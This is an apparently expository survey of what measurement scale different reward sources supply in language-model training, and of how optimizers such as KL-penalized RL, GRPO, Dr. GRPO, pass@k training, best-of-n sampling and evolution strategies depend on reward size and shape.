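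Kallus also simulated judges with known rewards and moved their noise step by step away from the logistic shape. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly from comparisons and assumes Bradley–Terry, performed about as well as the alternatives when the noise was logistic, but worse than them as the noise became less logistic. A method that estimated the link from the data did best throughout. DPO's performance declined similarly with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but that experiment had only four repetitions and Kallus treats it as a qualitative illustration.

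All of this assumes the same link for every pair. Kallus explains that if the noise may differ between pairs, and we know only that the better answer wins more than half the time, we can generally recover little more than the sign of each difference.

An example from Whitfill and Slocum suggests that the noise does differ. An answer without an obvious spelling error would beat an otherwise identical answer with the error nearly every time, and so would accurate medical advice over dangerously wrong advice. Bradley–Terry assigns similar gaps to both pairs, because agreement among judges depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. More data from the same judges wouldn't correct this.

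### Ratings as ordered classes

Ratings can show that two answers are both bad, which a comparison between them can't. But averaging ratings, or training a reward model to predict "3 out of 5" as the number 3, assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, makes a similar assumption. It divides the range of predicted returns into one interval per rating, with boundaries that the designer specifies, and pulls each run's predicted return towards the midpoint of the interval for its rating. With five equal intervals between 0 and 1, it pulls three-star runs towards 0.5 and four-star runs towards 0.7.

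*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* replaces this with a method called R4, which uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, R4 takes one run from each class, adds up the rewards that the network predicts for it, and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and class. If runs from classes 1, 2 and 0 come out with ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds. (In practice a smoothed ranking stands in for the exact one, so that the network can learn from small changes.)

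The paper proves that a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it gives every run in a higher class more reward than every run in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes and that the network can represent the rater's true reward.

In tests on three simulated robots, with ratings generated from the true reward, R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns than the earlier rating method on every robot. Six further tasks, where ratings arrived during training, also included three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three of these tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Each method received the same number of labels, although a person must watch two runs to give a comparison and only one to give a rating.

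Eight people then rated 100 real runs for each task they took on, and each person chose how many classes to use. The number ranged from 4 to 12, so a "4" was the top mark for one person and a low mark for another. R4 again beat the earlier method on both tasks in the study.

R4 doesn't assume equal steps, but it can't recover the true step sizes. Many reward functions with different spacings reach the lowest loss, and the reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes average return under whichever one the network found. The difference in spacing matters little when actions have predictable results, as in these robot simulations, but it matters more when a policy has to choose between gambles.

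### Scores from a language-model judge

The marks a language model gives when it grades answers from 1 to 10 are a poor basis for an interval scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings of each answer. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time. The marks also bunched near the top of the scale. On a 5-point scale, Llama3 70B gave both answers in a pair the same mark more than 40% of the time. A 10-point scale reduced this to 27%.

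Girrbach and colleagues get finer scores by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. This breaks ties, and it raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on benchmarks of paired answers. But averaging marks of 1, 2, 3 and so on still assumes that the steps between them are equal.

More direct evidence about spacing comes from Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, who compared nine language models with human raters on a ten-item questionnaire about hateful comments on social media. They used a Rasch model, which psychologists developed to place ratings on a common scale. In this model, the log-odds of a rater choosing response k over the response just below it are

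θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the item, α the severity of the rater and τₖ the threshold for response k.

When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model once to the human ratings and once to the language models' ratings, the two fits ranked the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916). The items were spaced similarly at the mild end, but the three at the severe end (dehumanization, violence and genocide) lay much further apart in the fit to the language models' ratings. On those three items, the threshold for a stronger response was sometimes lower than the threshold for the response before it, so the five response options did not work as five successive steps. The language models still agreed closely with each other on most items, so high agreement between judges doesn't show that a rating scale works. They also differed in severity,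 which matters if a training run mixes scores from several judges. These are ratings of people's comments, and the distortions might differ for a rubric about chemistry answers.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related model to judges, treating each whole-number mark as a band on a hidden scale of quality. Each wording of the judge's prompt has its own cut points between bands. The hidden scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the paper fixes the scale's centre and spread by convention. Such a model can convert ordinal marks into an interval scale, but the spacing depends on the assumed noise, as it did for comparisons.

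Sometimes judgments don't supply even an ordinal scale. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines two kinds of inconsistency in language-model judges. In the first, a judge gives A a higher score than B but chooses B when it sees the two together. In the second, its choices run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of numbers can reproduce.

### Pass or fail

A program that runs tests on code, or compares a final answer with the correct one, gives only two marks. Because there are only two, any change that keeps their order is a positive affine transformation. For example, replacing 0 and 1 with −5 and 20 is the same as multiplying by 25 and subtracting 5. A policy that passes more often has the higher average whichever numbers the designer picks, as long as a pass scores higher than a failure. For one prompt, knowing which mark is better is therefore enough to give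 an interval scale.

Rewards that give partial credit may not be proportional to a program's usefulness. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes five of ten tests gets half the reward of one that passes all ten, although it may be useless.

Pass/fail marks also don't determine how much one prompt is worth relative to another. Giving one point for each solved problem treats an easy exercise and a hard proof as equally valuable. The checks are compatible with any other positive weights, and if a model can improve on one problem only by getting worse at another, the weights determine which it learns.

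### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts. One gives the better medical advice and the other writes the better letter. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the advice and the other about the letter. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

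Such trade-offs arise in training. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum found that the average loss fell, but 27% of the validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with.

One proposal is to ask annotators how much money they would pay to replace one answer with another, then train the score differences to match those amounts. If the amounts are accurate and cover every possible answer, maximizing the average score selects the preferred model. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs this way and reported that each judgment took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

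In the most direct test, labelers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained two chatbots on the full dataset, one with amounts and one with DPO. They favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% with DPO. When each pair was weighted by its amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The chatbot trained on amounts did worse on style, which suggests that it gave up small improvements for larger ones. Both chatbots were weak, with win rates against GPT-4 on a standard test of 5.9% for amounts and 3.8% for DPO.

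The amounts warrant caution. Nobody actually paid, people often say they would pay more than they do, and the theory assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much to a person as $1. To combine labelers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, on the grounds that rewards can be rescaled. But their uniqueness theorem allows one scale factor for the whole reward, not one per person. Their method therefore assumes that everyone cares equally about the answers on average, which no individual's choices can establish.

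Many datasets record how strongly annotators prefer an answer by asking whether it is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers have turned these labels into numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta's engineers tried requiring the gap between the two answers' scores to be larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the label. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Nvidia's engineers multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1. Both choices make "significantly better" count three times as much as "slightly better", for no stated reason.

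Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between labels from the data, together with the scores. Their best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. Performance hardly changed when they shifted the training labels by one level, because the thresholds moved to compensate.

They also found that the average size of a wrong score gap was 87% smaller than with plain Bradley–Terry. Some of that reduction may come from a change of unit, since their method penalizes large thresholds, which limits the spread of the scores. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the unit.

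Kaufmann and colleagues use even less of the numerical information. They rank comparisons by strength, for example "A beats B by more than C beats D", and train the score gaps to follow that ranking. Under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of gaps determines the scores up to a linear transformation, so ordinal judgments about differences can produce an interval scale.

Preference strength is hard to measure well. On a dataset with four annotators per comparison, labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved a reward model's benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly. Agreement among the four annotators improved the score by 3.0 points, but it has the same weakness as Bradley–Terry, because annotators can all agree about a difference as minor as a spelling error.

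### Scales by source

The table lists the scale each source supplies when its assumptions hold. Both a and a(x) are positive, and anything marked with (x) may vary by prompt.

| Source of reward r | Scale | Admissible transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without noise | ordinal within each prompt | any increasing function, a different one for each prompt |
| Comparisons with logistic noise | difference within each prompt | r + C(x) |
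| Comparisons with unknown noise, the same for all pairs | interval within each prompt, with one unit for all | ar + C(x) |
| Comparisons with noise that varies between pairs | ordinal within each prompt | any increasing function, a different one for each prompt |
| Amounts one person would pay | interval within each prompt, with one unit for all | ar + C(x) |
| Star ratings by one person with a steady standard | ordinal | any increasing function, the same for all prompts |
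| Rubric scores from one language model with fixed wording | ordinal at best | any increasing function, the same for all prompts |
| Pass/fail checks | interval within each prompt | a(x)r + C(x) |

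## When does the size of a reward matter?

The size of the gap between two scores matters when an optimizer has to trade the reward off against something else. In language-model training, that is usually a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, or the rewards for other prompts. The size doesn't affect an optimizer that only maximizes the average reward. Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the size of the gap, but pass/fail checks don't.

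### Reward against a KL penalty

Engineers often want a model to earn more reward without changing too much. They compare its policy π with a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a prompt x is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that π gives. It is 0 when the two policies agree, and it grows as π makes answers common that used to be rare. The optimizer then maximizes

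average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away.

There is an exact formula for the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact proof, which starts from the answer:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

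If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence for each answer.

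Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy favours the better answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises the odds to exp(2/0.5), or about 55 to 1.

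This optimizer therefore needs a difference scale within each prompt, which Bradley–Terry scores supply. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the best policy gives the better answer as often as judges prefer it, which is 73% of the time when its score is 1 higher. With β at 0.5, it gives that answer 88% of the time. If judges have the same values but choose less consistently, the gaps between scores are smaller, and the same β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. An engineer who replaces one reward model with another should compare the spread of their scores before reusing β.

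*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that popular training algorithms optimize objectives that only approximate this one. The formula describes the result such training tends toward, but a real run may produce a different one.

### Fixing the distance instead of the price

Engineers can also set a limit on the average KL divergence and let β follow from it. Kallus shows that the best policy then has the same form, with β at whatever value uses up the limit. Doubling the rewards doubles that β, so r/β doesn't change. In the example, odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a divergence of 0.33. If 0.33 is the limit, rewards of 2 and 0 lead to a β of 1 and the same odds of 7.4 to 1. The size of the unit no longer matters, and an interval scale is enough. (The limit has to be tight enough to have an effect. A policy that always gives the better answer has a divergence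 of only 0.69 here.)

Rewards still have to be in the same unit for every prompt. Suppose two prompts, A and B, both look like the example, and the limit of 0.33 applies to their average divergence. If the designer doubles the rewards for A only, the best policy ends at about 16 to 1 on A and 4 to 1 on B, instead of 7.4 to 1 on both. It uses more of the allowed divergence on A, where the same change in the policy now adds more reward, and less on B. With a fixed β of 0.5 there is no shared limit, so A would go to 55 to 1 and B would stay at 7.4 to 1.

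### What pass/fail training maximizes

For problems with checkable answers, many engineers leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps a policy near answers that a learned reward model scores accurately, which is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the answers. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation.

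Without a penalty, doubling all the rewards does not change the best policy, but the relative weight of different prompts can still matter. An algorithm can change these weights even if the rewards stay the same. Davis and Recht (2025) work out the weights for several common algorithms in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

All of these algorithms repeat the same loop. The model gives M answers to a prompt, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the algorithm turns the marks into a weight Zᵢ, called the *advantage*, for each answer. It then moves the model's parameters by a small multiple of the average of Zᵢ∇log π(yᵢ|x). ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters, so ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely.

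Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Davis and Recht prove that for a broad family of advantages, the average update on that prompt is h′(p)∇p for some function h. The algorithm therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over all prompts. The slope h′(p) is the weight it gives to a small increase in success on a prompt that the model currently answers correctly with probability p.

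- REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, uses the mark itself as the advantage. Its average update is the sum of π(y|x)∇log π(y|x) over the correct answers. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, that sum is ∇p. So h(p) = p, and the weight is always 1.
- Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the correct ones. It divides by the number of correct answers, roughly pM, where REINFORCE divides by M. The update becomes about ∇p/p, which is the slope of log p.
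- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the average mark of the M answers from each mark and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the average direction, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the model can't make every answer more likely at once. For marks of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the update becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

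The GRPO result is idealized because it uses the true average and standard deviation instead of estimates from a few answers. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for any number of answers, which yields the rows for eight answers below.

| Algorithm | Weight h′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many answers | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
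| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 7.7 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, idealized | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | exact formula | 2.6 | 1.86 | 2.6 |

The number of answers makes a large difference on hard prompts. At p = 0.01, eight answers are all wrong 92% of the time, and then neither rejection sampling nor GRPO makes any update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for rejection sampling, more answers change the objective as well as reducing noise. The weight 1/p equals the infinite sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, and M answers give exactly the first M terms. A single answer gives only the first term, 1, which is REINFORCE. In the paper's experiments, a training method based on this result outperformed GRPO on every model and task tested.

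Designers can also choose a function F(p) to maximize and derive the update from it. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) does this by scaling the ordinary update by F′(p), which amounts to multiplying the prompt's rewards by a number that the algorithm recomputes as the model improves.

### Rewarding the best of several answers

One popular choice of F is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope, which is the weight, is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4, the weight is 3.9 at p = 0.01, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and nearly 0 at p = 0.99.

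Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study what happens when pass@k replaces the average reward but the KL penalty stays. They prove that the best policy is the same as in ordinary training with every reward multiplied by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p* is the best policy's own success probability on that prompt. The reason is that close to the best policy, a small change in p changes pass@k in proportion to its slope there, as an ordinary reward of that size would. The value of p* depends on the reference policy's success probability p_ref through

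k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹ = β log[ p*(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p*)) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the factor by which training raises the odds of success. Solving the equation with β = 0.1 gives the following results.

| Success before training | After training, k = 1 | After training, k = 4 | Reward multiplier, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 99.9% | 55% | 0.36 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 72% | 0.09 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.004 |

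With k = 4, a correct answer to the hardest of these prompts counts about 100 times as much as a correct answer to the easiest. But all three multipliers are below 1, so raising k also weakens training overall unless the designer lowers β. With k = 4, the multiplier exceeds 1 only on prompts where p* is below 37%.

Matrenok and colleagues want to reduce *sharpening*, in which training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but narrows the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. To compute the multipliers, they sample 30 answers per prompt from the reference model. This took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. The estimated success rates are rough for hard prompts. If the true success rate is 1%, all 30 answers are wrong 74% of the time, and the prompt then gets the largest possible multiplier, k.

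OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B were trained on competition mathematics and tested on problems from the 2026 AIME, a harder contest. Ordinary training, with k = 1, usually gave the largest gain when the model had one attempt, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt but did better with many attempts.

Matrenok and colleagues also compared their multipliers with PKPO, a method that optimizes pass@k directly and needs at least k new answers per prompt at every step. On the hardest validation problems, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other in all four comparisons at the k used for training. The multiplier method generated 128,000 answers per run, while PKPO generated 256,000 with k = 2 and 512,000 with k = 4. The similar scores are good evidence that the multiplier does what the theorem predicts.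 It is less clear that a larger k keeps helping, since with 16 attempts, training with k = 4 instead of 2 raised OLMo's score from 92.2% to 92.5% but lowered Qwen's from 89.4% to 88.3%.

For graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, the corresponding goal is *max@k*, the average of the highest reward among k answers. One multiplier per prompt is no longer enough to match this goal. Matrenok and colleagues prove that ordinary training matches max@k if the designer transforms the rewards, stretching the scale around each reward value by a factor of k times Fᵏ⁻¹, where F is the fraction of the best policy's answers that score no higher than that value. With k = 4, the scale shrinks by half around the median answer and stretches 2.9-fold around an answer at the 90th percentile. The scale stretches more near the top because a small improvement to a top answer is more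 likely to raise the highest of the four rewards than a small improvement to a middling one.

The code-generation experiments used a simpler version that replaces each reward with the share of the reference model's answers whose rewards it equals or exceeds, so only the order of the rewards within a prompt matters. As in mathematics, the untrained model caught up with the one trained with k = 1 when given enough attempts, while models trained with k above 1 kept more of their lead.

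### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's subtraction and division cancel any positive scaling of all the rewards for one prompt and any constant added to them. GRPO therefore ignores exactly the transformations a(x)r + C(x) that pass/fail checks leave undetermined, so it is sound for such checks in the sense defined earlier. REINFORCE with one point per solved problem is sound only if the designer values all problems equally.

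But GRPO also discards information that a designer may want to convey through the size of rewards. A designer can't make a prompt count for more by raising its rewards. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the pass@k multiplier cancels too, and they avoid this by applying it after the division. GRPO removes the scale of graded rewards too. In a group of two answers, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as rewards of 0 and 1 do.

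Liu and colleagues object to dividing by each group's standard deviation because it gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". Many reinforcement learning systems divide advantages by a standard deviation, but they usually use that of the whole batch, which scales every prompt equally. Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group average. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to comparing each answer with the average of the others, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

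In experiments, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. However, it removes both the division by the standard deviation and a division by the length of each answer, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. The experiments dropped both divisions at once, so they give little evidence about the standard deviation by itself.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, look at the standard deviation alone and explain why GRPO's updates are largest at p = 0.5, where its weight h′(p) is lowest. The update is the weight times ∇p, and a model's success probability p is hardest to change when it is close to 0 or 1. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the update is p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. A prompt at p = 0.5 gets an update about 25 times as large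 as one at p = 0.01 under Dr. GRPO, but only about 5 times as large under GRPO.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They calculated that, with very large groups, problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so the shift is small at that common group size.

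In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Each prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one could not make another worse. Part of the difference may come from step size, since dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every update at the same learning rate.

Whether GRPO's weighting is a defect depends on the goal. If the goal is the highest average success rate, Liu and colleagues are right that GRPO maximizes a different function. The rewards don't determine the goal, however, and a designer may have good reasons to favour hard problems. But that can't explain GRPO's weighting, which is symmetric and gives a gain at 99% success as much weight as a gain at 1%. The weights of log p and pass@k, by contrast, keep falling as the success rate p rises. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer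 any function h(p) over p itself, and they aren't sure why GRPO's function would be a good one.

### When the weighting changes the final policy

Davis and Recht also argue that the choice of h may matter less than the table of weights suggests. For a single prompt, every increasing h ranks policies in the same order. With many prompts, a model that can represent any policy and is trained to the optimum will solve every prompt with certainty, whichever h the algorithm uses. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually give similar results with enough data. The weights affect only the path of training, unless training stops early or the model has to get worse at one prompt to improve at another.

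This argument fails with a KL penalty, because the penalty stops the model from reaching certainty. In the pass@k example with β = 0.1, the hardest prompt ended at 99.9% with k = 1 and at 55% with k = 4. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate of GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a fixed value above the reference model's.

The argument also assumes that a given answer is always right or always wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events that are partly random, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

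In a simulation with 20 kinds of events, the policy could choose any probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each kind. GRPO drove its predictions to 0.99 for events with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 for those below. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the gap was 0.002.

Suppose an event has true probability q, and all the predictions in a group are close to some value v. Raising a prediction slightly increases its reward at a rate of 1/v if the event happens, and lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 − v) if it doesn't. At v = q these effects balance on average, since q × 1/q equals (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q). But the spread of rewards within the group is also proportional to 1/v if the event happens and to 1/(1 − v) if it doesn't, so dividing by this spread makes both effects the same size. The average push on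 the prediction is then proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on v. If the event is more likely than not, the push is always upward, and the prediction rises until it reaches the maximum.

In this task, the division puts rewards for the same question in different units depending on how the event turned out, but averaging over outcomes requires a common unit, just as averaging over prompts does.

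The effect also appeared when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since it was 67% with the division and 68% without it. Accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability is above or below one half.

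Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the result of training when the reward for an answer depends on the other answers in its group, as with a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates the balance between two answers at which training settles. With groups of four, the division moves this balance from 0.875 to 0.686, and a 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695 when trained.

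### Effects on training alone

Even when the size of the rewards doesn't change the best policy, it can affect whether and how fast training reaches it. With plain gradient ascent, doubling the rewards doubles every step, as doubling the learning rate would. Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore has almost no effect, although suddenly changing that constant partway through a run causes a few steps of the wrong size. Multipliers that differ between prompts still have an effect, because the running estimate covers all prompts together.

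Dividing by a group's standard deviation makes some steps large. In a group of 64 answers, a correct answer's advantage is 1 if half the answers are correct, but √63, or about 7.9, if it is the only correct one. The *Reinforcement Learning* survey warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

Some algorithms, such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), train a second network called a *critic* to predict the return, and subtract its prediction from the actual return to get the advantage. The critic has to learn the offset and scale of the rewards. If a designer adds 100 to every reward and the critic starts out predicting 0, every answer at first gets an advantage near 100. Updates then reinforce whatever the model sampled, good or bad, until the critic learns the offset. Scale also matters if the critic and the policy share layers of one network. Once the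 critic has adjusted, doubling the rewards doubles the policy's part of the training loss but quadruples the critic's squared error, so the critic's error has more influence on the shared layers.

Engineers also commonly cap the length of each gradient, a practice called *gradient clipping*. Suppose the cap is 1 and two batches of prompts produce gradients of length 0.5 and 2. After clipping, the lengths are 0.5 and 1, so the second batch has twice the influence of the first. If the designer doubles the rewards, the gradients have lengths of 1 and 4, and clipping reduces both to 1, so the batches have equal influence. Adam can't restore the original ratio because clipping happens first. To get the same run after multiplying the rewards by c, an engineer who uses plain gradient ascent has to multiply the cap by c and divide the learning rate by c. With Adam, changing the cap is enough.

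## What happens when scores are bent but their order is kept?

With only two possible scores, every change that keeps their order is a positive affine transformation. With three or more, a change can also bend the scale, making some gaps larger relative to others, as squaring does to 0, 6 and 10. Some optimizers use only the order of the scores, so bending the scale doesn't change their results. Others start to favor safer or riskier choices.

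### Best-of-n sampling and rank-based evolution

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers to a prompt from a model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores preserves their order, so sampling keeps the same answer. The function can differ between prompts, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give a formula for the result. Let u(y) be the *quantile* of answer y, meaning the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score lower, with each tie counting as half. If ties are negligible, best-of-n gives answer y with probability

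n · π(y|x) · u(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Any of the n draws may be y, and each of the other n − 1 then has to score lower, which happens with probability u(y), so y becomes n·u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times as common as in the original model. With n = 10, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as common and a median answer about 50 times as rare. Bending the scores doesn't change these figures, because u(y) depends only on the order of the scores. The KL divergence from the original model doesn't depend on the size of the scores either. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10.

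A method that uses only the order of scores is still vulnerable to mistakes in that order. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer beats one from the original model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the reward model orders most pairs of typical answers correctly. If n is too large, it picks answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. They also show that ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a high average true reward, since their measure of error counts a misordered pair the same whether the gap between the two answers is tiny or huge. They question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare answers.

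*Evolution strategies* can also work from order alone. They train a model without computing gradients. At each step the optimizer makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies. It then moves the original parameters by a weighted sum of the noise, with larger weights for copies that did well. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) bases the weights on ranks, to make the method invariant to every increasing transformation of the scores. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies evolution strategies to language models, offers a choice between ranks and standardized scores. For five copies that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9, the two kinds of weight are:

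| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weight | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standardized weight | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.46 | 2.00 |

Standardized weights are nearly the same for the first four copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of billion-parameter language models, although researchers had long believed that the method couldn't train modern language models.

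Rank weights remove the effect of a bend only when it is applied to the number the optimizer ranks, which is usually an average over many prompts. Suppose one copy is the cautious chemistry policy, with an average mark of 6, and another is the bold one, with an average of 5. Squaring the averages gives 36 and 25, which keeps the ranking, but squaring each mark before averaging gives 36 and 50, which reverses it.

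### Bends as attitudes to risk

A *concave* bend, such as a square root, makes each further point worth less than the one before, while a *convex* bend, such as squaring, makes it worth more. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(r) is at most f(average r) if f is concave, and at least f(average r) if f is convex. An optimizer that maximizes the average bent score will therefore accept a lower average reward in exchange for reliability if the bend is concave, or for a chance at a very high score if it is convex. In the chemistry example, squaring lowers the break-even point from 60% to 36%, and taking square roots instead raises it to 77%.

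*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a concave transformation, the logarithm, to train agents that gather evidence before answering. The training signal favours actions with the highest average logarithm of eventual accuracy, discounted for delay. Suppose one plan always leads to 50% accuracy, and another leads to 95% or 15% with equal probability. The second plan has the higher average accuracy, 55%, but its average logarithm is −0.97, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the agent learns to make steady progress rather than gamble.

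A concave transformation also directs effort toward improving weak answers. If the reward is the square root of the score, raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising one from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a treatment of uncertain rewards that it calls optimistic, which replaces an uncertain reward r with β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). Because the exponential is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the result is never below the average reward. With β = 0.5, an answer whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 counts as 1.66, while an answer with a certain reward of 1 counts as 1. If the uncertainty comes from a poorly informed reward model, this steers training towards the answers that the model scores least reliably.

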